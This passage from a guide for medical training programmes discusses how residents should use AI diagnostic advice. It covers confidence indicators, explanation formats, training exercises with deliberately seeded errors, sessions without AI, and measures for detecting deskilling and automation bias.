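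Averaging the models' confidence ratings can correct a mistake made by one model, but not a mistake shared by all three. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If GPT-5.1 is 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis but the other two models give it 60% and 55%, the average is 70% and the light is red. If all three give the wrong diagnosis 95%, the light is orange, the same as for a correct diagnosis with those ratings, and if all three give it 100%, the light is green.

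The test probably makes the system look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. When a model gets a diagnosis wrong on its own, it may well rate that diagnosis highly, and models trained on similar material may also rate it highly. A doctor who has learned to check less when the light is green could then be less careful than a doctor who sees no light.

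The 7.6-point rise is still encouraging because the score covered all six cases. If the lights had made physicians reject good advice as often as bad, their average would not have risen like this. But the interval is wide, and the physicians saw the traffic light and the accuracy figure together, so the trial can't show whether the light added anything to the figure. A programme could easily give its residents an accuracy figure too, provided that it came from cases like those they see.

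### Explanations and lists

The form of an AI's answer may affect how easily a doctor spots a mistake in it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw a different form of answer from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

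| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first on the list | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them judge whether GPT-4 was right. The last column only partly supports this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They followed it much more often with the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so a doctor stops thinking of others.

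The formats also differed in accuracy, which makes them harder to compare. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave only a diagnosis, and seven when it put a diagnosis at the top of a list. The 80% and the 30% therefore come from different sets of cases, and some of the extra errors may have been more convincing. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning gave no significant advantage.

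Asking for the reasoning is still sensible because it gives the supervisor specific claims to check, but it isn't a safeguard in itself. Highlighting areas on X-rays hardly helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and a written argument can persuade as well as inform. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. A first-year medical student may respond more like the laypeople than the physicians.

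Programmes should worry more about the result for lists, because expanding a differential is one of the most common ways residents use AI. A supervisor can ask the resident what is missing from the AI's list as well as which item is right. Residents can more easily spot what is missing if they wrote their own list first.

### Teaching with seeded errors

Teachers can put errors into AI advice as a training exercise, as researchers do in experiments. The trainee works through an invented case, sees advice that may be wrong, and decides what to do. The teacher then reveals any error. *From authoring to editing* proposes similar exercises for AI-written clinical notes. Students would review a note after a simulated consultation and look for false statements, omissions and words attributed to the wrong person. They would start these exercises before their clinical placements and apply the skill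 during them.

Such exercises should include plenty of correct advice. If every answer contains a mistake, students can succeed by rejecting everything, which would be a poor way to use an accurate tool. The exercises should also include omissions, such as a plan that never mentions the patient's kidney disease. In Skitka's simulator, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so a lecture alone may not prevent the latter.

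Practice at catching errors would be very slow with a realistic error rate. If the advice is wrong in 5% of cases, a resident who completes 20 cases has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors. A teacher might reasonably include errors in a quarter or a third of cases, although residents are probably more alert in the exercise than on the ward.

Some of the practice should be timed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants switched from a correct assessment to the AI's wrong one about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an effect. It appeared to make the resulting errors more severe.

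Teachers should never plant errors in advice about real patients. They should correct every planted error before the session ends, because uncorrected errors could cause mis-skilling. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers lead a discussion after AI case practice, which would be a good time to correct the errors.

### Periods without AI

A resident who always has AI available gets little chance to find out what they can do without it. Ochsner suggests replacing one written case report in each teaching block with an oral presentation given without notes or AI. A programme could also have trainees work without AI in one clinic session a week, while the attending could still use it for the patient's benefit.

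These sessions can provide practice, measurement or both. For measurement, the resident shouldn't choose the cases, because most people would choose easy ones. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a method that programmes could copy. Each physician in the experiment managed four to six written cases with AI advice on all but one, which the researchers picked at random, so they could measure unaided performance without a separate examination.

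A programme can learn little about a resident from one case, but 40 residents doing one each month would produce 480 unaided decisions a year. It could compare residents at the same stage from year to year, as long as the cases stayed equally difficult.

### What a programme should track

Four measures together can show whether a rule is working.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Randomly chosen cases without AI, and observed examinations |
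| Acceptance of wrong advice | Seeded errors in cases where the trainee's first answer was right |
| Rejection of right advice | Correct advice in cases where the trainee's first answer was wrong |
| Undisclosed use | Anonymous surveys, compared with what trainees tell supervisors |

Unaided performance matters most, because accuracy with the tool can hide a decline in skill. Suppose residents are right 60% of the time alone, 80% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, and that the tool is right in 85% of cases. Their accuracy with the tool is 74%. If their unaided accuracy falls to 50% over the next year but their results with the tool stay the same, the tool's apparent benefit grows from 14 points to 24. By the break-even formula, the tool would now need to be right in only 25% of cases instead of 50%. A programme that tracked only the benefit would mistake the residents' decline for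 an increase in the tool's value.

Programmes also need to track when doctors reject AI advice, or they may mistake stubbornness for good judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A correct suggestion changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in only about 8%. More warnings about AI would be unlikely to help doctors who already reject correct advice.

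Small samples can mislead. A resident who resists six of ten seeded errors could plausibly have a true resistance rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Results from one session are useful for teaching that resident, but a programme should pool results from many residents before it changes a rule for everyone. It should also decide beforehand what results would lead to a change, so that enthusiasm or alarm about AI doesn't determine how it interprets them.

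A programme should tighten the rule if residents' unaided performance falls below the standard for their stage of training, or below the scores of earlier residents on the same test. It could require more sessions without AI, or withhold the tool for the affected skill until residents regain that skill. It should also tighten the rule if the tool's wrong advice does more harm than its correct advice prevents. Teachers can estimate this with the break-even formula, using the tool's real error rate instead of the one in the exercise and giving more weight to dangerous mistakes.

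The programme should relax the rule for residents who meet the unaided standard, usually keep their right answers when the tool is wrong, and usually correct their own mistakes when it is right. They might start by consulting the tool without asking first in the areas where they have passed. They would still need retesting to detect deskilling. The programme should also retest the tool after each major update, because users may not notice a decline in its accuracy.

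If residents often reject correct AI advice but perform well without AI, the programme should drop some of its warnings about AI and teach them how to check a suggestion quickly. If they reject correct advice and also perform badly without AI, they need more medical knowledge before changing the rule on AI use will help much.

Undisclosed use is harder to interpret, because a resident may hide it when the rule is too strict, the approved tool is slow, or they can't do the work without AI. If most residents secretly use AI for diagnosis but do well on unaided tests, the programme could allow supervised use and stop punishing those who admit to it. If those who hide it also do badly unaided, the programme should restrict AI for diagnosis until they improve, and have supervisors watch them work instead of relying on residents' own reports.
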